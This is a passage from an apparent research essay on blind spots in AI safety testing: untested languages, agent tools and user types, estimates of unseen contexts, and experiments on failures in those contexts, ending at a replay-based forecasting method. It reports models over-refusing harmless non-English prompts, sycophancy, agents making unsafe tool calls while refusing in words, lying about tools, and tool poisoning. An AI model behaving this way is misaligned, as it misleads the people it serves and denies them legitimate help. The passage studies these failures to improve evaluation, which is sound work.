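These methods can find only contexts that appear in the log, and the people who prepare a log often remove the material that matters most for safety. Kim and colleagues excluded WildChat conversations that were flagged as toxic or not in English, which left about half of the 3.2 million. They also dropped prompts that were longer than 7,000 characters or began with known jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules). These choices were reasonable for a study of security questions, but a tester who used the cleaned data to look for gaps would find no untested languages and few attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so better data on attacks may be hard to find.

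Some conversations never reach the analyst because users delete them or business customers keep them private. The company can allow for this if it knows what share of use is missing from its logs. Suppose the logs cover 90% of use, and 5% of the logged use is in untested contexts. Then at least 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of all use is untested. The share could be as high as 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%, if none of the unlogged use is in a tested context.

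People who never became users are harder to count. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes a similar problem with customer surveys, where a firm can't tell who chose not to answer unless it has a list of everyone it invited. A deployment log contains no such list, so it omits, for example, a Catalan speaker who left after finding the chatbot's help page only in English and Spanish. If the company translates the page, that person may become a customer in a context that the evaluations don't test.

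Conversation logs can omit features that affect whether an answer is safe. A 13-year-old and a teacher may ask about alcohol in the same words, and an answer that suits the teacher may be unsafe for the child. If the logs don't record users' ages, a company can't tabulate conversations by age or recover the ages by clustering the text. The company would need account records or a user survey.

Logs also can't show how people will use a model that doesn't exist yet. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats the mix of prompts as something that users and the model produce together. Replacing the model can therefore change the mix, and a benchmark made from old prompts won't reflect that change. For example, if a company's next model is good with spreadsheets, customers may start giving it spreadsheets that they never gave the old model. The company would see this in an A/B test, which gives the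 new model to some real users, but it would miss any changes that happen after the test ends.

### Estimating the share of contexts not yet seen

Even with a complete log, the company may be able to label only a sample. Suppose it labels 1,000 conversations, finds 60 contexts, and writes tests for all of them. The value of u in the sample is now zero, but the sample probably missed some contexts. The Good–Turing method estimates what share of use these missed contexts make up. I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

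The estimate is the number of contexts that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the company's sample looks like this:

| Times a context appeared | Contexts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 25 | 25 |
| 2 to 9 times | 20 | 95 |
| 10 times or more | 15 | 880 |

The estimate is 25/1,000, so about 2.5% of use is in contexts that the sample missed. This works because exactly 25 of the 1,000 sampled conversations have a context that appears in none of the other 999, so the next conversation should also have about a 2.5% chance of being in a new context. The method also agrees with the earlier example of 100 contexts that each make up 0.1% of traffic. In 1,000 draws, about 37 of them would appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 3.7%, and the contexts that the draws miss do make up about 3.7% of traffic.

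*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved for independent samples. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time, and with 100,000 it is within 1.6 points. The guarantee holds for any distribution of contexts, so the error is often much smaller. In simulations of two distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true share.

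Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by generating many inputs, and treats each new kind of program behaviour as a biologist would treat a new species. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a fuzzer has found no errors so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to AI failures that testers have not yet seen. The standard method requires testers to fix the sample size in advance. If they keep checking and stop when the estimate looks low, they tend to stop too early. The paper develops a bound that remains valid whenever they stop.

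A context that appeared once in the log may still be too rare to evaluate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to contexts observed fewer times than a chosen minimum.

The estimate depends on the labels in the same way as u. If the company counts two paraphrases of a request as different contexts, more contexts appear only once and the estimate rises. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text by its form, which separates paraphrases, so it treats its estimates as upper limits.

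Repeated use by the same people has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of 100 users who each contribute ten chats in a single language, no language appears exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate for languages is therefore zero, even if the next user is quite likely to write in a new one. The company can avoid this error by counting users instead of chats.

The estimate also applies only to further draws from the same log. If a filter removes every Catalan conversation before the company takes its sample, the estimate will be 2.5% whether Catalan speakers are 0.1% of its customers or 30%. To find out how many customers speak Catalan, the company would need information from outside the log, such as sales by region or a customer survey.

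## Audits of the languages, tools and users that safety evaluations cover

The chatbot company can compare its tests with its log. Outside researchers can rarely see either, so they have mostly looked for omitted contexts by counting what public test sets contain. To show a positivity violation, they also need evidence that people use AI systems in the missing contexts.

### Languages in public safety datasets

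Of the 144 public safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 (78.5%) are entirely in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and there is one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 include English and at least one other language. The review covers text datasets that anyone could download by 17 December 2024. Röttger and colleagues found many of them by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which may have favoured datasets known to English-speaking researchers, so the true English share could be somewhat lower.

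The count is almost two years old, but researchers still cite it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) does so when introducing a new set of 1,400 test prompts in each of 12 European languages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a larger group of 210 safety benchmarks, mainly to examine how well they measure risk. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) has a newer count of languages, covering 51 multilingual benchmarks for general tasks such as answering questions and summarising. It found that 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark, which might test only sentiment analysis.

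Some safety datasets cover many languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten languages each for XSafety and MultiJail, 17 for PolyGuardPrompts, and one each for JailbreakBench, WildGuardTest and Aegis-2.0. Its own dataset covers English and seven languages of Southeast Asia, a region of 671 million people. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists 28 languages for RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts.

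A prompt set in many languages can look more varied than it is. MultiJail's 3,150 prompts are 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. As *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out, translated benchmarks test for the same harms as their English source, so they can miss local ones.

The gap depends on which datasets a company runs. The share of datasets in English doesn't measure it directly, because one suitable Japanese dataset is enough to test Japanese. English makes up 61.8% of ShareChat's conversations, so a company with the same mix of users that ran only English tests would have an untested share of at least 38.2%. Japanese is also common in ShareChat, but none of the 144 datasets is only in Japanese. Some of the 16 mixed ones may include it.

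No public log gives reliable language shares for all AI use. Kim and colleagues warn that WildChat probably overrepresents users interested in technology, because its creators collected the conversations through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. Companies tend to report use by region instead of language. *How are AI agents used?* lists the United States as the source of 26.0% of use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in November 2025, and Europe as the source of 20.5%. These figures suggest that a large share of use is in languages other than English, but location doesn't determine language, since people in India may write in English and people in Texas may write in Spanish.

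### Multilingual claims checked one language at a time

A dataset may cover some of its languages much better than others. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited training and evaluation resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate "slice" and compared claims about it with the tables in the dataset's paper and with the downloadable files.

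The audit covered 21 resources with 25 language slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One resource was only a retest of another's prompts, which left 20 datasets. These include NaijaOffens, which is advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but its developers never released them.

The table shows the origin of each language's material on six kinds of harm. "Native" means people wrote it in that language, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to their culture.

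| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated only |

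Hausa has the least coverage, while Swahili and French each have native material for four harms. Swahili has native material on misinformation because researchers collected tweets around an election, but French has none. The amount of text online in a language therefore doesn't fully predict which harms its datasets cover.

The table also overstates coverage for chatbot testing. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili slices consist of social media posts, which can test whether a filter recognises abuse but are not requests that someone would type to a chatbot. The audit's only requests originally written in Hausa are 14 prompts by a single author, which no other native speakers reviewed.

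Several claims about whole datasets did not hold for Hausa. The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit unsafe answers, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains 300. UbuntuGuard's developers present it as covering ten African languages and used the same translation process for each. They set a minimum translation score of 70 but released the Hausa policy documents, which scored 66.37, along with the Swahili ones, which scored 93.30. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the process could handle the language but failed on the policy documents.

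Swahili has the opposite problem, because it has less separate material than its ten slices suggest. Four of the datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. One contains 101,014 labelled items, all merged from three earlier collections. A company that tested a filter on several of these datasets would partly be repeating the same test.

Evaluations can also cover a language, a tool and a topic separately but omit the combination. An international group of AI safety institutes tested agents on 156 Swahili-language tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. We can't learn from these tasks how a chatbot answers a Swahili speaker who mentions suicide, or from the chat datasets what an agent does with a Swahili speaker's bank details.

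Only one person graded each slice, so another grader could easily rate the severity of the gaps differently. The audit's findings about missing files and low scores are more solid because anyone can check them. The audit's three languages can't represent the world's thousands, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, also found that many African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages of other regions.

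### Agent tools and the tests that include them

The gap looks much larger for tools. *How are AI agents used?* counted 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers bundle these tools into packages called servers. The study used a language model to sort the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

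Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, though they make up only 36% of published tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) misreports the 27% and 65% figures as shares of all tools.

Safety tests include very few of these tools. Acharya and Gupta describe MCPTox, which has 1,312 test cases using 353 tools from 45 real servers, and MCP-SafetyBench, which has 20 types of attack in five domains. MCPTox's 353 tools equal about 0.2% of the public total.

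That percentage greatly overstates the gap, because many tools do nearly the same thing. The tool study matched its tools to only 2,060 of the 18,796 work tasks on a US government list, an average of about 86 tools per matched task, though it describes this detailed matching as less reliable than its broader categories. Use is also concentrated. Servers from registered companies supply about 5% of the tools but account for 58% of downloads, so a test of a small, well-chosen sample could cover much of what people install.

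A tester can reasonably put two tools in one context if both overwrite files without confirmation. But a tool that moves files to a recycle bin and one that deletes them permanently may match the same task, and a mistake with the second is much worse. The study suggests that future work could sort action tools by how reversible their effects are, which would help testers choose.

The count understates the gap for general-purpose tools. A tool that controls a web browser is one entry among 177,436, but an agent can use it to shop, apply for a visa or delete an email account. A test that uses the tool to book a flight covers the tool but leaves most of its uses untested. Such general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. Combinations of tools add further gaps. Acharya and Gupta note that a tool that reads files and one that sends email can leak private documents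 when used together, even if each is harmless alone.

Coverage also depends on the type of test. MCPTox studies "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a tool's description. The chatbot company's agent might resist all 1,312 attacks and still delete the wrong folder when an honest customer gives it a vague instruction. The evaluation would include file editing, but not for ordinary customers.

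Tests also go out of date quickly as new tools appear. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578.

### Downloads and tool calls

The 65% figure for action tools counts downloads, so it may not match their share of use in deployment. A developer can install a server once and let an agent call its tools 10,000 times, or install it on every new virtual machine and never call them. *How are AI agents used?* has download data for only 3,854 of its 19,388 servers, and these data leave out tools that run on someone else's computers. According to the study, downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

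The data also don't distinguish between tools on the same server. The study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on that server. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, an installation adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only reads files. Agents probably read several files for each one they change, so the action tools' share of calls could be well below 65%.

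The study compared its download data with records of use from Smithery, a registry that also handles connections to tools. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads and 80% of uses on Smithery, so the broad pattern is similar, but the share of all other tools doubles from 10% to 20%. The rise in action tools is therefore good evidence that testers should include them, but a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give them. To set those weights, the chatbot company needs its own log of tool calls.

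### Topics and styles of prompt

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompts in five public safety benchmarks by clustering them. The prompts separated most clearly into six clusters, which a language model labelled with topics such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

The sets concentrate on different topics. GretelAI's prompts are largely about privacy, while WildGuardMix has many about self-harm. A company that used only GretelAI would learn little about how its chatbot responds to someone in crisis. The sets also differ in prompt length, with a median of more than 700 characters in GretelAI and WildGuardMix and between 55 and 136 in the other three. If prompt length affects how often a model fails, a difference between two sets' results could come from length instead of topic.

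The method can show that one benchmark lacks a topic that another has, but not that all five lack a topic, because a cluster forms only where there are prompts. Six clusters are also too few to reveal narrow gaps. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the benchmarks equal weight, which ignores how likely each kind of prompt is in deployment.

Some newer prompt sets label more than a prompt's topic. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports results separately for plain requests and jailbreak templates, for Chinese and English, and for each turn of a conversation. A company can use such labels, instead of labeling every prompt itself, to check whether it has tested, for example, a long conversation in Chinese.

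### Kinds of user

At least one major evaluation set does record a user type. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association. Its 24,000 prompts cover 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The companies that wrote the prompts had to divide them evenly between two personas: a naive user, who asks directly for something harmful, and a knowledgeable user, who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

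These labels describe how people ask and don't distinguish them by age or profession. Both personas include "malicious or vulnerable users", so a 13-year-old who asks directly how to stop eating and an adult who asks directly how to poison someone are both naive users. The personas omit expert attackers, whom MLCommons plans to add. They also omit people who are neither malicious nor vulnerable, although these people probably make up most of a typical chatbot's customers and can still receive dangerous medical advice.

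The designers chose the even split, and it is not an estimate of real use. To reweight the results, the chatbot company would need to know what share of its customers fits each persona, but its log doesn't record people's intentions. It could have someone label a sample of conversations, but the labeler couldn't tell a convincing excuse from a true explanation.

Röttger and colleagues call for dataset developers to say more clearly whether they have vulnerable, malicious or adversarial users in mind. They note that the growing number of jailbreak tests may represent sophisticated attackers but doesn't capture the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm. In their audit, Onuoha and colleagues filled in a form for each slice with 31 fields, including the script and the labellers' backgrounds, but none for the kind of user a prompt represents.

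### Tests that developers keep private

An audit of public datasets can't establish that a developer has never tested a context, because some developers also test on undisclosed data. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 model releases behind the 50 top-ranked language models in July 2024. Sixteen reported safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed data. Three, including Meta's release of Llama 3, reported results only on undisclosed data. Any of these developers might have used thousands of Hausa prompts that such an audit would miss.

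The number of public datasets can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Across the 29 releases, developers reported results on only 14 public safety datasets, and they used six of those just once. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Practice may have changed since 2024. Still, a Swahili dataset helps Swahili speakers only if developers use it, and a dataset's inclusion among the 144 doesn't show that any developer did.

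MLCommons keeps the 12,000 prompts it uses for official AILuminate grades confidential so that developers can't tune their models to pass them. But it publishes the number of prompts per hazard, the two personas and the language, which was only English at the first release. Outsiders can therefore tell, without seeing those prompts, that the first official grades did not cover French.

Other developers could do the same by publishing the number of tests and the share of use for each combination of language, tool and user type. Anyone could then calculate how much use falls in untested combinations. The failure rate in those combinations would remain unknown until someone tested them.

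## Experiments measuring failures in commonly omitted contexts

The easiest assumption is that an AI system fails as often in an untested context as in the tested ones. The chatbot company assumes this about its file-editing agent when it rescales the chat weights. Researchers can check this kind of assumption by changing one feature of a use, such as the language, keeping the rest as similar as they can, and comparing the results. Their experiments indicate how wrong the assumption can be, though they don't give the failure rate of the company's own agent.

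### The same prompts in twelve Indian languages

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 English prompts about caste, religion, health, politics and other sensitive subjects in South Asia, including 125 harmless ones for comparison. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, among them Hindi, Tamil and Odia. Each of ten models answered all 6,000 translations, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to a prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

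This test is very strict because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 labels would match about 12.8% of the time.

Grading errors could also explain much of the disagreement. People labelled 3,000 of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o, corrected for chance, was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means they chose the same label as GPT-4o about 76% of the time, if they used the four labels in the same proportions. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and GPT-4o labelled each answer correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors, all 12 labels would be correct only 4% of the time. The real errors probably cluster on the same difficult prompts, which would raise that figure, but I don't think the 12.8% is good evidence about how much the models' behaviour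 changed.

The labels have other problems. GPT-4o was told to count an appropriate refusal as "safe", but it could also choose a separate "refusal" label, so two equivalent refusals can count as a disagreement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut answers off at 200 tokens (pieces of words), and in one of their examples, GPT-4o labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Translation was probably a smaller problem, since reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced only 28.

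The share of safe answers is a more useful measure. Its standard deviation across languages was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o labelled 1% of Grok-3's answers unsafe, compared with 50% of Qwen 1.5's.

### Separating behaviour from translation and grading

Comparing two models on the same translations helps separate these causes. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated English safety tests into 11 languages and gave them to two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of 200 unsafe prompts in English, but 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Its refusal rate was significantly lower in nine of the 11 languages than in English. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate was largely stable across languages, at 81.5% in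 English and 75.1% in Turkish.

Both models received the same Turkish prompts, and Gemma 3 12B graded both sets of answers. If the translations had made harmful requests harmless, or the grader had missed refusals written in Turkish, both refusal rates should have fallen by similar amounts. Qwen's fell by 6 points and Llama's by 28, so most of Llama's drop probably came from Llama itself. A clumsy translation might still confuse one model more than the other.

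A direct check of the translations supports this reading. Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma classify each prompt as harmful or benign without seeing the other versions. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 7.1% benign in Turkish. Even if every one of these was a translation error, they would explain only about a quarter of Llama's drop. (The 7.1% covers four test sets together, so the figure for these particular prompts could be higher.)

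Qwen had a different safety problem outside English, where it refused more safe prompts. It refused 6.4% of them in English and between 13% and 24% in the other languages. A company that counted only harmful answers would conclude that language makes little difference to Qwen, but the chatbot would often refuse harmless questions from its Bengali-speaking customers.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

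Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They used 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic in each language, or about 1.13 million test items across the six models.

For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, instead of having the models write replies. In one example, a user who plans to evade taxes asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The researchers computed the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each reply, so that length alone wouldn't decide the result. They counted an item as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher.

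The table shows the percentage of sycophantic items. High-resource languages have plenty of training text, and low-resource languages have less. The "zero-shot" languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are almost absent from the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
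| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies that cover those languages. But Sarvam-M's average was about 20% in both groups across the first 33 languages, and its figure for the other five was 56.8%. Those averages would have given someone who tested only the first 33 no reason to expect the higher figure.

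The translations could have caused some of the increase, because different translation systems handled different languages. NLLB translated 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones. But Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M stayed level on those same translations, so bad translation alone probably doesn't explain Mistral's 25-point rise. No such comparison is possible for the zero-shot languages, because every model got worse in them. Two bilingual annotators per language reviewed the translations. They gave the same rating 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many translations they approved.

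The scoring method makes the zero-shot results harder to interpret. A model that couldn't read Khmer would choose between the two replies almost at random and score about 50%. Four of the six models scored between 45% and 58% in the zero-shot languages, so part of the increase may reflect poor comprehension rather than a greater willingness to agree. Guessing can't explain why several models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a general preference for replies that begin with "yes" might.

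### Identical answers for different users

The failure rate can also depend on who the user is, even when the system gives everyone the same answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance, using questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with one.

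Without a profile, the three models' average ratings were between 4.6 and 5.1, or about "safe". For highly vulnerable users, they fell to between 2.8 and 3.2, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they rose slightly, to between 5.1 and 5.8.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a bit less and weighing yourself once or twice a week, which is ordinary advice for most people. One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, and for her the same advice could trigger a relapse.

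Because o3 rated identical answers both times, the drop of about two points must come from a change in what counts as safe, not from a change in the advice. The chatbot company could test every question its customers ask and still get the failure rate wrong for vulnerable users if its graders don't know who is asking.

The size of the drop depends heavily on ratings from the judge, o3. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate these ratings against human experts' ratings, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. The judge might also lower its rating whenever a profile sounds vulnerable, even if the advice isn't dangerous for that person. Researchers could test this by pairing answers with profiles whose problems are irrelevant to the question and seeing whether the ratings still fall.

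Users often tell a chatbot something about themselves. A second study added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers, so this time the advice could change. For each theme, Kempermann and colleagues chose the facts by asking 100 chatbot users what they would be most likely to mention and ten professionals what mattered most for safe advice. The two lists were similar. With five facts, the ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the ratings that o3 gave without a profile. People may disclose less or more than they say they would.

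### The same requests with and without tools

Several experiments compare a model on its own with the same model inside agent software. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests, worded identically, to four GPT models directly and then through five scientific agents built on those models. They sampled three answers to each request and counted a failure if at least one was harmful. The table shows how many percentage points each agent added to the model's failure rate.

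| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself and on 72% inside DrugAgent, but STELLA did not change its failure rate. None of the agents increased GPT-6-Luna's failure rate on these plainly worded requests, although 50 requests are too few to rule out an increase of a few percentage points. Besides tools, the agents add instructions, background information and repeated calls to the model, so Lee and colleagues can't tell how much of any change comes from the tools.

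Adding a search tool can by itself make a model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five small models the same prompts with no search, with Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. Llama 3.2 3B's refusals fell from 98% to 86% with Wikipedia, but its average safety rating fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5, a difference small enough to be chance. Fewer refusals therefore don't always mean much more harm. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama's ratings were nearly the same with and without web search.

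These two experiments graded written answers, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was ordinary chat, and another gave the model tools, such as one for wire transfers. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as going ahead without a required approval. The software recorded the calls but didn't carry them out.

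| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of unsafe tool calls. Qwen3 and Llama refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen3 made almost twice as many unsafe calls. Command R made the fewest unsafe calls, partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

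The second version added tools and also explicitly asked the model to use a particular one, so the experiment measures the combined effect of having tools and being told to use them. When the developer's instructions included a safety reminder, Gemma made unsafe calls on 3% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 25% under neutral instructions. For Qwen3, the reminder lowered the figure from 63% to 39%.

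A model can also refuse a request in words while carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found this in all six models they tested, and 219 cases remained even when the instructions stressed safety. If the chatbot company reused its chat grader for the agent and gave it only the text to read, the grader would count these cases as passes.

The chatbot company most needs to know how often its agent deletes the wrong file when an honest customer makes a reasonable request. None of these experiments measures that, and the rate couldn't be compared with chat anyway, because a chatbot without tools can't delete anything. The closest figure comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of tool-enabled runs with harmless requests, depending on the model. They report this as a check on the rules, so many of those cases may be false alarms.

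### Predicting one context from others

Raking fills in a missing combination by assuming that changing one feature always adds the same amount to the failure rate, and some of these results can test that assumption. For the sycophancy data, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages on neutral topics, such as diet, should then predict the gap on safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities. The prediction is fairly accurate, with errors between 0.2 and 6.3 points across the six models. For Qwen 2.5, for example, the gap was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones.

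The same formula does badly on the chemistry agents. DrugAgent added 70 points to GPT-5.2's failure rate, so the formula predicts that it would add 70 to GPT-5.5's, but it added 46. Using GPT-5.5 to predict GPT-5.6-Luna gives an error of 28 points, and using GPT-5.6-Luna to predict GPT-6-Luna gives an error of 18. A company that replaces an agent's model can't assume that the old test results still apply, even if the agent's software hasn't changed.

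Shah and colleagues report that a language's resource group, family and script together explain 61% to 91% of the variation in sycophancy between languages, depending on the model. But 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in the data that use their script, so the regression can fit each of those 13 perfectly, whatever its sycophancy rate. A high figure therefore doesn't show that the regression could predict sycophancy in a language outside the data.

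Most of the large changes made the system less safe, so assuming equal failure rates is more likely to underestimate failures than overestimate them. But the published results probably exaggerate the typical difference, because researchers tend to study contexts where they expect trouble. Some comparisons found no increase in failures. Search made no measurable difference on harmless prompts, STELLA didn't increase any model's failure rate on plainly worded requests, and Sarvam-M was as reliable in Hindi's group of languages as in Spanish's.

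Most of these tests use prompts likely to cause failures, so a difference in percentage points can't be applied to a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. A ratio may carry over better, though nobody has shown this. Llama failed to refuse about 12 times as many unsafe prompts in Turkish as in English, and DrugAgent multiplied GPT-5.2's failures by 36. If the chatbot company's agent failed 36 times as often as its chats, the overall rate would be about 3.5 per 10,000 instead of 1.26. The company could include 36 among the factors it tries, but it shouldn't treat 36 as a maximum, since the correct factor in the earlier example was 79.

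A small test can find differences as large as Llama's. Given 50 unsafe prompts in each language, Llama would fail to refuse about 15 in Turkish and about one in English. Fifty prompts are far too few to detect rare failures.

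## Replaying deployment traffic through a new model

A company whose product is already in use can get far more than 50 prompts per language from its own traffic. Before releasing a new model, it can take conversations that people had with the old one, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The test cases have the same mix of contexts as past use and can include contexts that no tester thought of.

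### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
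4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and freeze it. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

With this design, q(c) is context c's share of past traffic. If people use the new model in the same mix of contexts, q(c) equals p(c) and the results need no weights. Positivity holds for every context in the traffic that the company samples from, although a finite sample can still miss a rare one.

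The replay covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model's answer or how the model would then respond to them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the study forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involve conduct such as lying about tools. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

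### Comparing the forecasts with simpler methods

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well this test and the replay predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with a new model. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

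Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change, but the real rate rose or fell each time. For the other ten changes, the replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. When smaller changes are included, the replay was right 20 times out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16 times, though this is still a small number of cases.

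Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
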